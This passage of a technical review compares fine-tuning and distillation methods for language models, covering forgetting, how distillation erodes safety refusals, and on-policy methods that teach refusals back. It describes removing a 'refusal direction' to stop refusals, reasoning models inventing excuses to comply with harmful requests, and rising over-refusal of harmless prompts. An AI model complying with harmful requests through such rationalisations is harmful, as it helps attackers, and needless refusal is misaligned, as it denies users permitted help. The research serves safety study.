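| Training task | SFT: new task | SFT: general benchmarks | SDFT: new task | SDFT: general benchmarks |
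|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT also preserved a model's long reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, averaged 4,612 tokens per answer on medical questions, with 31.2% accuracy. SFT on answers without reasoning cut the average to 3,273 tokens and lowered accuracy to 23.5%. SDFT reduced the average only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

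SDFT could also teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with questions about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. SFT reached 80% accuracy and SDFT reached 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SFT scored 80% and SDFT scored 98%. These results are compatible with Tang and Yang's failure to teach facts with reverse KL, because SDFT used forward KL in practice and its teacher had both the article and the answer in its prompt.

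However, the students also copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." although their prompts contained no such text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly stopped this. The fix might be risky for refusals, where the first few tokens can matter most.

All these results may occur because on-policy training changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, concluded that the amount of forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model, even when many others exist. However, Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between this divergence and forgetting. In the general-knowledge experiment with Llama 1B, SFT on the model's own answers changed it less than SFT on the larger model's answers, yet caused more forgetting.

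### Gentler fine-tuning

These comparisons may overstate how much forgetting SFT has to cause. In the SDFT experiments, the researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the new task, which can favour large updates that unnecessarily harm the student's other behaviours. Piskorz and colleagues had already found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than who wrote the training text did.

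Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran experiments from both research groups with lower learning rates and smaller batches. The largest change came when Llama 8B learned general-knowledge questions:

| Training | Gain on the new task | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, learning rate 0.00005, batches of 128 | 9.34 | −33.00 |
| SFT, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 12.13 | +0.55 |
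| Reinforcement learning | 11.95 | −1.22 |

The gentler SFT learned more and showed no forgetting on average. In the tool-use experiment, similar changes to SFT raised the post-training IFEval score from 40.05% to 69.86%, slightly above SDFT's 69.11%, and lowered accuracy on the new task by only about one point.

On-policy training kept an advantage in some cases. For Llama 1B on general knowledge, gentle SFT gained 6.23 points and lost 2.72 elsewhere, while reinforcement learning gained 8.65 and lost only 0.09. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam and allowed an average loss of at most 3 points elsewhere, SFT gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates before the model's general abilities collapsed. But choosing settings only by accuracy on the new task caused unnecessary forgetting with SDFT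 too.

*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* likewise found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage but does not always eliminate it. Developers cannot easily tell from the new task when training has done too much damage. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights had moved, but neither measure distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. They could still choose good settings using only three retention tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and refusals.

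*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 training runs to test directly whether student-written text helps when everything else is equal, which a lower learning rate doesn't show. The teacher was a model with the reference answer in its prompt, and the student was a copy without it. The researchers varied which of the two wrote the training text, how quickly the teacher followed the student's updates, and the direction of the KL divergence. They measured retention on five general benchmarks, including IFEval.

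Retention was almost the same whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. But teacher-written text taught new rules much better when the task contradicted the student's habits, for example when it had to do arithmetic in base 9 and the prompt did not mention base 9. This is probably because a student that keeps writing in base 10 gives the teacher few useful prefixes to correct. Switching the KL direction affected retention in only one of the two models.

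Students trained with SFT usually learned the most in these runs, but they retained less than students that reached the same accuracy through most forms of self-distillation. Within self-distillation, teacher-written and student-written text gave similar retention, so something else must explain the advantage over SFT. One possible explanation is that matching the teacher's probabilities requires smaller changes than matching the tokens of a reference answer, because the teacher is a version of the student. But the SFT text also came from outside the model, so these runs do not separate the effect of the targets from that of the text.

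*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a student learning to code forgets more when trained by SFT on its privileged teacher's answers than when trained on-policy. That comparison also changes both the text and the targets, so it does not contradict Zuin and colleagues' result.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Training a student on another model's text can damage abilities unrelated to that text. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, the researchers trained several students on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but some did much worse on mathematics that required long reasoning.

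Qwen students also got worse at mathematics after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models, so weak teachers were not the whole reason for the decline. The researchers argue that the students had adopted an unfamiliar style of reasoning and used it badly. For example, Qwen models normally use headings and typeset formulas in mathematics, but they stopped after training on answers from a Llama model.

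Two tests support this explanation. In one, half the training examples carried a label for the student's own style and half a label for the teacher's. The student reasoned normally under the first label and poorly under the second, so its original ability was still there. In the other, a small amount of SFT on chat answers the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its mathematical ability. Restoring a behaviour therefore does not always require on-policy distillation.

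The same study also tested whether off-policy text does harm when it doesn't come from another model. The researchers asked models to answer like pirates, then trained each one on its own pirate answers without that instruction. These answers were off-policy because an ordinary prompt would rarely have produced them, but training on them did little harm to reasoning. IFEval scores fell, which is unsurprising because talking like a pirate can itself break an instruction about style.

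*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that the source of the training text matters. SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, which was closer to the teacher. But only the Gemma model had already received instruction training, so the teacher's model family may not explain the whole difference.

### Safety measured separately

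Most of this evidence does not concern safety. The Thinking Machines assistant experiment measured knowledge and instruction following, and the LessWrong study measured both of these and reasoning. The SDFT experiments and those of Zuin and colleagues used general benchmarks that did not test refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests but averaged the scores with those for other tasks, so a small average drop does not show that refusals survived.

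Joshi and colleagues reported the safety scores separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and SDFT, choosing settings for both learning and retention. WildGuardTest measures refusal of harmful requests, and WildJailbreak measures resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Training | IFEval | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak |
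|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 77.2% | 21.5% |
| Science, SFT | 64.2% | 75.1% | 18.0% |
| Science, SDFT | 57.7% | 73.0% | 13.4% |
| Tool use, SFT | 65.8% | 73.8% | 17.6% |
| Tool use, SDFT | 60.6% | 74.3% | 15.8% |
| Bar exam, SFT | 50.4% | 65.2% | 10.7% |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 50.0% | 70.9% | 11.8% |

All six trained models became less safe on both tests, although none of the training was about safety. SDFT had no consistent advantage over SFT. On science, where both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, SFT kept slightly more of the refusals and clearly more resistance to jailbreaks, though it improved 2.4 points less on the new task. On the bar exam, SDFT kept more of both.

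The bar exam results also show why instruction following is a poor substitute for a safety test. SFT lowered the WildGuardTest score by 12 points and SDFT by only 6, but a developer who checked only IFEval would have seen almost no difference between the two models, because both methods lowered that score by about 23 points.

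## How refusals are lost when students copy teacher answers

Distillation can make a student less safe, even when its teacher refuses almost every harmful request. Several problems can cause this. The teacher's answers may contain no refusals for the student to copy. The teacher may comply with harmful requests more often than the student did, and the student may learn to do the same. Fine-tuning may also weaken the student's tendency to refuse, regardless of who wrote the answers.

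A lack of refusals in the training data can explain why a student doesn't become as safe as its teacher. But for the student to become less safe than it was before, something in the training has to weaken its existing tendency to refuse.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Their later paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this is probably because safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its reply, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) explain in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*.

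Suppose a student trains on a helpful answer to "What percussion instruments are easy to learn?" The student already gives "Sorry" almost no probability as the first word, so training barely lowers that word's logit and instead raises the logit of a helpful opening such as "Here". The same weights determine the first word after a harmful request, so "Here" may become more likely there too, and no example in the data lowers it again.

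A modest shift in the student's logits can be enough to remove many refusals. If the student starts its reply to a request for a phishing email with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Here" 2% of the time, raising the logit of "Here" by 4 cuts refusals to 47%. If safety training changed little beyond the opening, a reply that starts with "Here" is unlikely to become a refusal later.

Researchers can also look for the damage in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. They average the activations $h$ over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and take the difference:

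$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a "refusal direction" from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken refusals by rotating this direction, or by moving the activations for harmful and harmless prompts closer together along it.

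### The effect of the prompt template

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) looked for both changes after distillation on harmless data. They also varied the prompt template, the format of the training examples. A chat template uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The plain alternative labelled the two parts "Instruction" and "Response".

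The students were instruction-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and their teachers were larger models from the same families. They trained on 11,435 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions with human-written answers. Half of the loss was SFT on those answers and half was forward KL to the teacher. The researchers also trained students with SFT alone, which shows what happens without a teacher. They tested every student with its usual chat template. The table shows attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests:

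| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat template | SFT alone, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
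| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both tests. SFT alone reduced safety slightly more than distillation did for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, so these models could become less safe without copying a teacher.

The teachers may still have contributed in the other cases. Budathoki and colleagues describe the teachers as standard instruction-trained models in one place and as fine-tuned in another. When they fine-tuned the larger Gemma model on the same data with the chat template, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. If they used fine-tuned teachers like this one, the students were not learning from safe models.

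The 29.8% figure for the plain-format Llama student looks unreliable. The figure was 12.6% with reverse KL, and 23.1% when half of the examples used the chat template, even though chat examples were expected to make things worse.

Plain formatting protected refusals partly because less of what the students learned carried over to chat. Gemma's average score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 after distillation with the chat template, but only to 23.6 with the plain format. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation, but their argument relies on the doubtful Llama figure.

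Training on plain prompts also moved some of the damage to requests in the plain format, which the usual test doesn't cover. The Gemma student trained this way complied with 41.0% of harmful requests in that format, up from 19.9% before training. For Qwen, the rate rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, above the 54.1% for the student trained with the chat template. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the format, so training on plain prompts gives little protection against deliberate misuse.

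Another test gave the teacher and the student the same examples but varied which of them used the chat template. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used it, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters most, but the damage seems to have depended on the combination. When only the student used the chat template, half of the training loss was the same SFT loss that had produced a 53.2% attack success rate by itself. The teacher's mismatched probabilities may have protected the student's refusals or kept it from learning much at all. The comparison includes no usefulness scores to show which happened.

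The internal measurements mostly fit the behaviour. After distillation with the chat template, the cosine similarity between the student's old and new refusal directions was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, where 1 means no rotation. With the plain format, it was at least 0.97 for all three. Distillation with the chat template also cut the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along Gemma's refusal direction from 369 to 176. However, the harmless prompts came from Dolly, which was also used for training, so the rotation may partly reflect changes in how the students process familiar prompts.

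Budathoki and colleagues then altered the direction in a small test with 40 harmful prompts. Removing it from the chat-template students raised compliance from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen, so those students still relied on what remained of it to refuse. Adding the original direction to the plain-format students made all three safer. But the researchers did not add it to the more damaged chat-template students, so the test doesn't show whether restoring it would repair them.

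### Students of reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek made some of the most widely used distilled models by fine-tuning six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek had trained R1 using reinforcement learning with a safety reward, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for the student models.

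Of the six students, only the 70-billion-parameter one allows a proper comparison of refusals before and after distillation. According to DeepSeek's model card, it began as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which already had safety training. The other five began as models without the "Instruct" stage, so they mostly gained any refusals they have during distillation. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that the six students' scores for identifying risky content fell by an average of only 2.17 points. But it treats Instruct models as the starting points, and a model can identify a risk and still comply with a harmful request.

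Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the 70-billion-parameter student alongside both its starting model and its teacher. The table shows the share of safe responses, so higher is better:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-distilled student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
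| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on all four tests. On the first and third, it was also less safe than R1, so its safety did not just drop to its teacher's level. On cyberattacks, it was safer than one of these models and less safe than the other, which could reflect R1's influence. The student also refused slightly more of the harmless prompts in XSTest (13 of 250, up from 8), so it had not become more likely to answer every kind of prompt.

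Whether R1 counts as an unsafe teacher depends on the test. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Zhou and colleagues also found R1 less safe than V3 on cyberattacks and code misuse, but safer on a broad set of policy violations, where 51.6% of R1's responses were safe compared with 38.8% of V3's.

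Other reasoning models lost far more of their refusals. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 harmful requests to models before and after they were trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Compliance rose from fewer than 5% of the requests before this training to between 60% and 95% after it. These figures count any reply that scored at least 2 on a five-point harm scale as compliance. That cutoff is low, but the gap is too large for it to be the main explanation.

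When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models directly whether the requests were harmful, the models still classified 95% to 99% of them correctly. But in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, the models' reasoning included an excuse for the request. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences.

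The models apparently did not copy these excuses from their training text. Yong and Bach searched the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train one model, s1.1, and found none of the excuses' common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". In the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, activations had shifted towards compliance by the end of the harmful prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. The excuses then caused the model to represent the request internally as less harmful.

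Models trained only with reinforcement learning made similar excuses, so a model can lose refusals this way without copying a teacher. If a distilled reasoning model complies more often than it did before distillation, that is therefore weak evidence that its teacher was unsafe.

### Separating the teacher's influence from the damage of training

To test whether the teacher matters, researchers can change the teacher and keep the student, the questions and the training settings the same. Tang and Yen (2026) came close to this in *Imprinting*. They had several teachers answer science and mathematics questions, kept only correct answers, and fine-tuned three students on them. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Some of the teachers had deliberately altered attitudes to harm, but two were ordinary models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2. On SORRY-Bench, these two complied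 with 29.1% and 54.3% of harmful requests. Their students' rates were:

| Student | Before | After answers from Qwen3-32B | After answers from Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 68.0% | 57.7% | 67.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 32.7% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B became less safe on this test with either teacher, even though Qwen3-32B was safer than the student had been. Fine-tuning itself explains this decline better than an unsafe teacher does. On HarmBench, the student's compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.5% to 21.0% with Qwen3-32B as teacher and to 26.5% with Mistral, which was less safe. The choice of teacher may therefore have affected the size of the decline.

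Granite became safer with either teacher, even though one of them, Mistral Small, complied with more than half of the requests, so Granite can't have gained its extra refusals by matching that teacher. Ministral improved clearly only with the safer teacher, as we would expect if some of the teacher's caution passed to the student through ordinary answers. Training on harmless data without refusals therefore doesn't always make a student less safe, and the starting model affects the outcome at least as much as the teacher does.

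Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report that a student distilled on a medical model's harmless answers gave unsafe replies to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 46% before distillation and 66% for its teacher. The cause of this loss is hard to isolate because the data had no refusals, the teacher was less safe than the student was before distillation, and the student was fine-tuned. All three could have contributed. The student became less safe than its teacher, which suggests that the teacher was not the only cause. Training the same student on human-written answers to the same questions would show how much of the loss occurs without a teacher.

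Adding refusals to the training data can teach a student to refuse again, but it reveals little about why the student stopped. When Yong and Bach trained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 with 50 examples of safe reasoning in the data, it refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. But those examples might restore refusals whatever caused the loss, including an unsafe teacher. Their success mainly shows that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse.

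### When students do learn to refuse

If missing refusals were the whole problem, training on a safe teacher's replies to harmful requests should solve it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and fine-tuned three students on its answers. On a separate test in ten languages, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of prompts. Yet all three students had higher rates of unsafe answers after training on everything it wrote:

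| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The Llama student's increase was too small to be statistically reliable, but the other two students' increases appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

An automated judge classed 57% of the teacher's safe answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discussed a sensitive subject or played along with a risky scenario without giving harmful help. A capable teacher can tell where to stop in a boundary answer, but a student that copies it also trains on a helpful opening after a harmful-looking prompt and may not learn that limit.

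When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, the Llama and Qwen students became safer than they had been at the start. This is clear evidence that students can learn refusals from teacher-written text. But the filter also removed over 40% of the training data, so the students made fewer updates. Training a student on an equally small random sample would show how much of the improvement came from making fewer updates.

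Fine-tuning still harmed both students. The Gemma student's rate of unsafe answers more than doubled, even though its training data consisted entirely of simple refusals. The Llama student became safer, but its score on school mathematics fell from 70.4% to 61.5%. Fine-tuning usually has the opposite effect, improving the skill and weakening refusals.

Some of the measured loss of safety may occur because the student couldn't give a usable answer, harmful or otherwise, before training. At that stage, 87% of Qwen3 8B's replies to Swahili prompts were invalid, meaning they were irrelevant or didn't form natural sentences. After training, the share of invalid replies fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount.

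A reasoning model's output can be unsafe training data even when its final answer is safe, because SFT also teaches the student to reproduce the reasoning before the answer. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on R1's safe responses still produced harmful ones. Some of R1's reasoning didn't identify the request as harmful, and some wavered over whether to help. A student that copies this wavering may end up complying with a harmful request.

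Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the reasoning can decide whether a model refuses or complies. They studied DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student on requests that it sometimes refused. In one test, they supplied the start of its reasoning about a request for help with identity theft and scored how fully it complied, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.00 when the reasoning began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" and 0.98 when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft".

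The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, with scores of 0.13 and 1.00. The two students began as different models but learned from the same teacher, R1, so they probably inherited the link between opening and refusal from it. R1's reasoning traces seem to have taught them to refuse, but whether they do depends heavily on how they begin.

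## Teaching refusals on the student's own replies

Learning to refuse can weaken a student's other abilities. The Llama student that trained on o1-mini's simple refusals, for example, got worse at school mathematics. Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability from safety training the safety tax. One common explanation is that the training answers come from people or another model, so the student picks up an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals. On-policy distillation doesn't need answers from either source, because the student trains on its own replies.

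Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind, called OPSA, in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, made before this training, with a safety instruction in its prompt that is never in the student's prompt.

### A teacher with a hidden instruction

OPSA needs prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, but no written answers. The teacher scores the student's replies as in self-distillation with worked solutions, except that an instruction replaces the solution and the loss is an equal mix of forward and reverse KL. For harmful prompts, the instruction is to refuse briefly, without partial help or academic discussion. For harmless prompts, it is to answer fully and not refuse.

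The teacher can pass on only the refusals that the instruction brings out. Before training, Fu and colleagues measured this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the instruction turns an unsafe reply into a safe one. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and chose the one with the highest rate. They also trained three small models with each of three instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. For every model, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer students.

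They report no matching rise in over-refusal, but their detailed results show one. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B refused 0.0% of the harmless prompts after training with the weakest instruction and 19.0% after training with the strongest.

### Whose answers, and how recent

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with two methods that use SFT. SafeChain trains the student on answers from another model, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model. ThinkSafe trains the student on answers it wrote before training began. When the student answered harmful prompts, its prompt included an instruction to refuse, and an automated judge removed the unsafe answers. SafeChain and ThinkSafe therefore differ in which model wrote the answers, while OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in using answers that the current student writes as training proceeds.

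The table gives average results on three collections of harmful requests, two tests of over-refusal, and five tests of mathematics, science and coding:

| Student and measure | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B: harmful replies | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Over-refusal | 1.7% | 2.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Reasoning | 51.7% | 39.0% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: harmful replies | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
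| Over-refusal | 0.2% | 1.3% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Reasoning | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B: harmful replies | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Over-refusal | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning | 84.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B: harmful replies | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
| Over-refusal | 0.7% | 2.6% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning | 61.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
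| R1-Distill-8B: harmful replies | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Over-refusal | 0.3% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning | 73.0% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

Most of the safety gain came with the switch from another model's replies to the student's own. Averaged over the five students, 41.3% of replies were harmful after training with SafeChain, 17.2% with ThinkSafe and 12.5% with OPSA. But some of the 24-point gap between SafeChain and ThinkSafe may come from ThinkSafe's use of a model instructed to refuse. SafeChain's safe answers may often have been milder than refusals, which would fit its low rate of over-refusal.

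For reasoning, the larger gain came with fresh replies. The students averaged 68.3% before training, 63.8% after SafeChain, 64.8% after ThinkSafe and 67.9% after OPSA, so on average OPSA nearly eliminated the safety tax. Its lead over ThinkSafe came mostly from one coding test (8.7 points) and the science test (4.5 points). OPSA led by under two points in mathematics and was slightly behind on the other coding test. Among the Qwen students, the safety tax mainly affected small models. After SafeChain, the smallest lost nearly 13 points and the largest lost none.

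The comparison between ThinkSafe and OPSA is partly matched. Both drew on the same 40,000 prompts, although ThinkSafe dropped harmful prompts for which it had no safe answer. They also used the same learning rate (0.00001), batch size and number of passes through the data. Their losses differed, because ThinkSafe's students learned to predict single tokens while OPSA's matched the teacher's full probabilities. Only OPSA's teacher was instructed to be helpful on harmless prompts, which could by itself explain OPSA's lower average over-refusal. Fu and colleagues also chose OPSA's refusal instruction by its effect on HarmBench, one of the three collections of harmful requests in the final test.

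The direction of the KL divergence seems to have mattered little. Qwen3-0.6B's combined score for safety and over-refusal was 88.8 with forward KL, 88.5 with reverse KL and 88.2 with the mixture, compared with 82.7 for ThinkSafe. This student already gave safe replies to about 17% of HarmBench requests before training, so reverse KL had some refusals to strengthen. None of these runs trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on fixed answers, which would show whether OPSA's advantage comes from fresh replies or from the richer training target.

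A second research group has since tested both methods. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, ran the published code for each, with its official settings, on three models:

| Student | Method | Safe replies | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | ThinkSafe | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| | OPSA | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | ThinkSafe | 93.0% | 2.8% | 74.1% |
| | OPSA | 96.7% | 6.4% | 73.6% |
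| R1-Distill-7B | ThinkSafe | 70.4% | 4.2% | 64.8% |
| | OPSA | 93.4% | 12.6% | 65.7% |

OPSA again produced safer students, but they refused more harmless requests in all three cases and had no consistent advantage in reasoning. The over-refusal tests were partly different from those in the first comparison, but the retest still makes it doubtful that fresh replies improve safety without drawbacks. Some of OPSA's gain may come simply from training the students more strongly to refuse.

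### Where the correction falls

Refusal training could harm reasoning less if it changed only the tokens that decide whether the model complies. To find those tokens, Fu and colleagues took 500 of the untrained Qwen3-0.6B's replies to harmful prompts and measured how much its predictions changed when they added the refusal instruction. The change was largest in the first 10 tokens and had faded by about the 30th. It was especially large at openings such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that begin a title or list.

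After training, OPSA's student was closer to the teacher than ThinkSafe's, including at these early tokens. This is weak evidence for OPSA, because the method trains the student to reduce this same difference.

Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence. They sorted these tokens by comparing the student's most likely word with the teacher's. If the student's word is "The" and the teacher's is "But" or "Wait", the teacher is turning toward a refusal. A change from "make" to "check" suggests a move toward considering the risk, and words such as "illegal" concern safety directly. But 71% of the tokens in this group fit none of these types. They were punctuation, common function words, topic-specific words, or places where both models preferred the same word with different confidence. This 71% accounted for 52% of the group's divergence.

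A hidden instruction changes a model's style as well as its decisions, and ordinary on-policy distillation teaches the student both. Liu and colleagues' method, EOPSA, filters the loss so that it applies only where the pair of words concerns safety. On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 tokens per reply, compared with 654 without the filter. They also limited the length of the student's replies early in training. Together, the two changes raised the share of safe replies from 83.5% to 91.2% and the reasoning score from 60.5% to 61.7%; the untrained model's reasoning score was 62.8%. The filter accounted for most of the safety gain, since 89.2% of replies were safe with the filter alone.

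However, training on tokens outside the filter also made the model safer. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model only at function words, about two tokens per reply, the share of safe replies rose from 54.4% to 75.6%. Training only at words that mark a turn, such as "But" and "Wait", gave 78.0%. Training on a random 2% of tokens gave 80.4%, compared with 90.0% for the same number of tokens chosen by the filter. A model uses the same weights for every token, so training it slightly toward the style of a refusing model can apparently make it refuse more too.

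The safety tax also depends on how far the teacher shifts the student's behaviour. In one run without the filter, Liu and colleagues replaced the frozen teacher every 100 steps with a copy of the current student, which received the same instruction. The share of safe replies rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. Larger models again lost little reasoning performance, about half a point or less. EOPSA raised the share of safe replies from 79.6% to 99.2% in Qwen3-14B and from 74.0% to 99.7% in Qwen3-32B, but their over-refusal rates rose by five or six points.

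### Replies that begin unsafely

Imitation learning theory suggested that student-written text should add little to a student's ability to refuse at the first token, and more once a reply has begun unsafely. Fu and colleagues ran a test that bears on this. They supplied the start of a compliant reply, let the student continue, and counted how often the result was harmful:

| Student | Before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
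|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% |

OPSA did better than ThinkSafe in all five students. After an unsafe start, its average rate of harmful continuations was 1.3%, compared with ThinkSafe's 6.4%, a reduction of 80%. On ordinary HarmBench requests, where the student wrote its own opening, the rate of harmful replies was 7.3%, compared with 13.1%, a reduction of 45%. The percentage reduction was larger after an unsafe start, as the theory predicts.

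The two reductions are not fully comparable, though, because Fu and colleagues used different classifiers to measure them. One judged responses to ordinary requests, and the other, which read only the final answer, judged the test with unsafe openings. This difference probably explains why ThinkSafe's students appear safer with an unsafe opening than without one.

ThinkSafe's result also counts against a strong version of the prediction. Its students never practised on their current mistakes, yet harmful continuations fell from 36.3% to 6.4% on average. Fixed refusals therefore accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The supplied openings came near the start of the reply, so the students only had to recover from a bad beginning, not from a half-written harmful reply.

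For longer starts, the main question is whether the teacher itself can recover from them. Researchers had tested this in mathematics by having the teacher continue the student's failed solutions, and Liu and colleagues did the same for refusals. The student wrote the first part of a reply to a harmful request, the teacher continued it with the refusal instruction in its prompt, and a judge decided whether the whole reply was safe. The teacher's success rate fell steeply as the student's part grew, and at the start of training it was below 75% when the student had written 256 tokens or more.

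Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the judge also reads the student's part, and a late refusal cannot remove instructions already given. But after 50 training steps, the success rate passed 75% even with 1,024 student-written tokens. The teacher had not changed, so the student's text must have become easier for the teacher to recover from. EOPSA therefore starts with replies of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones later.

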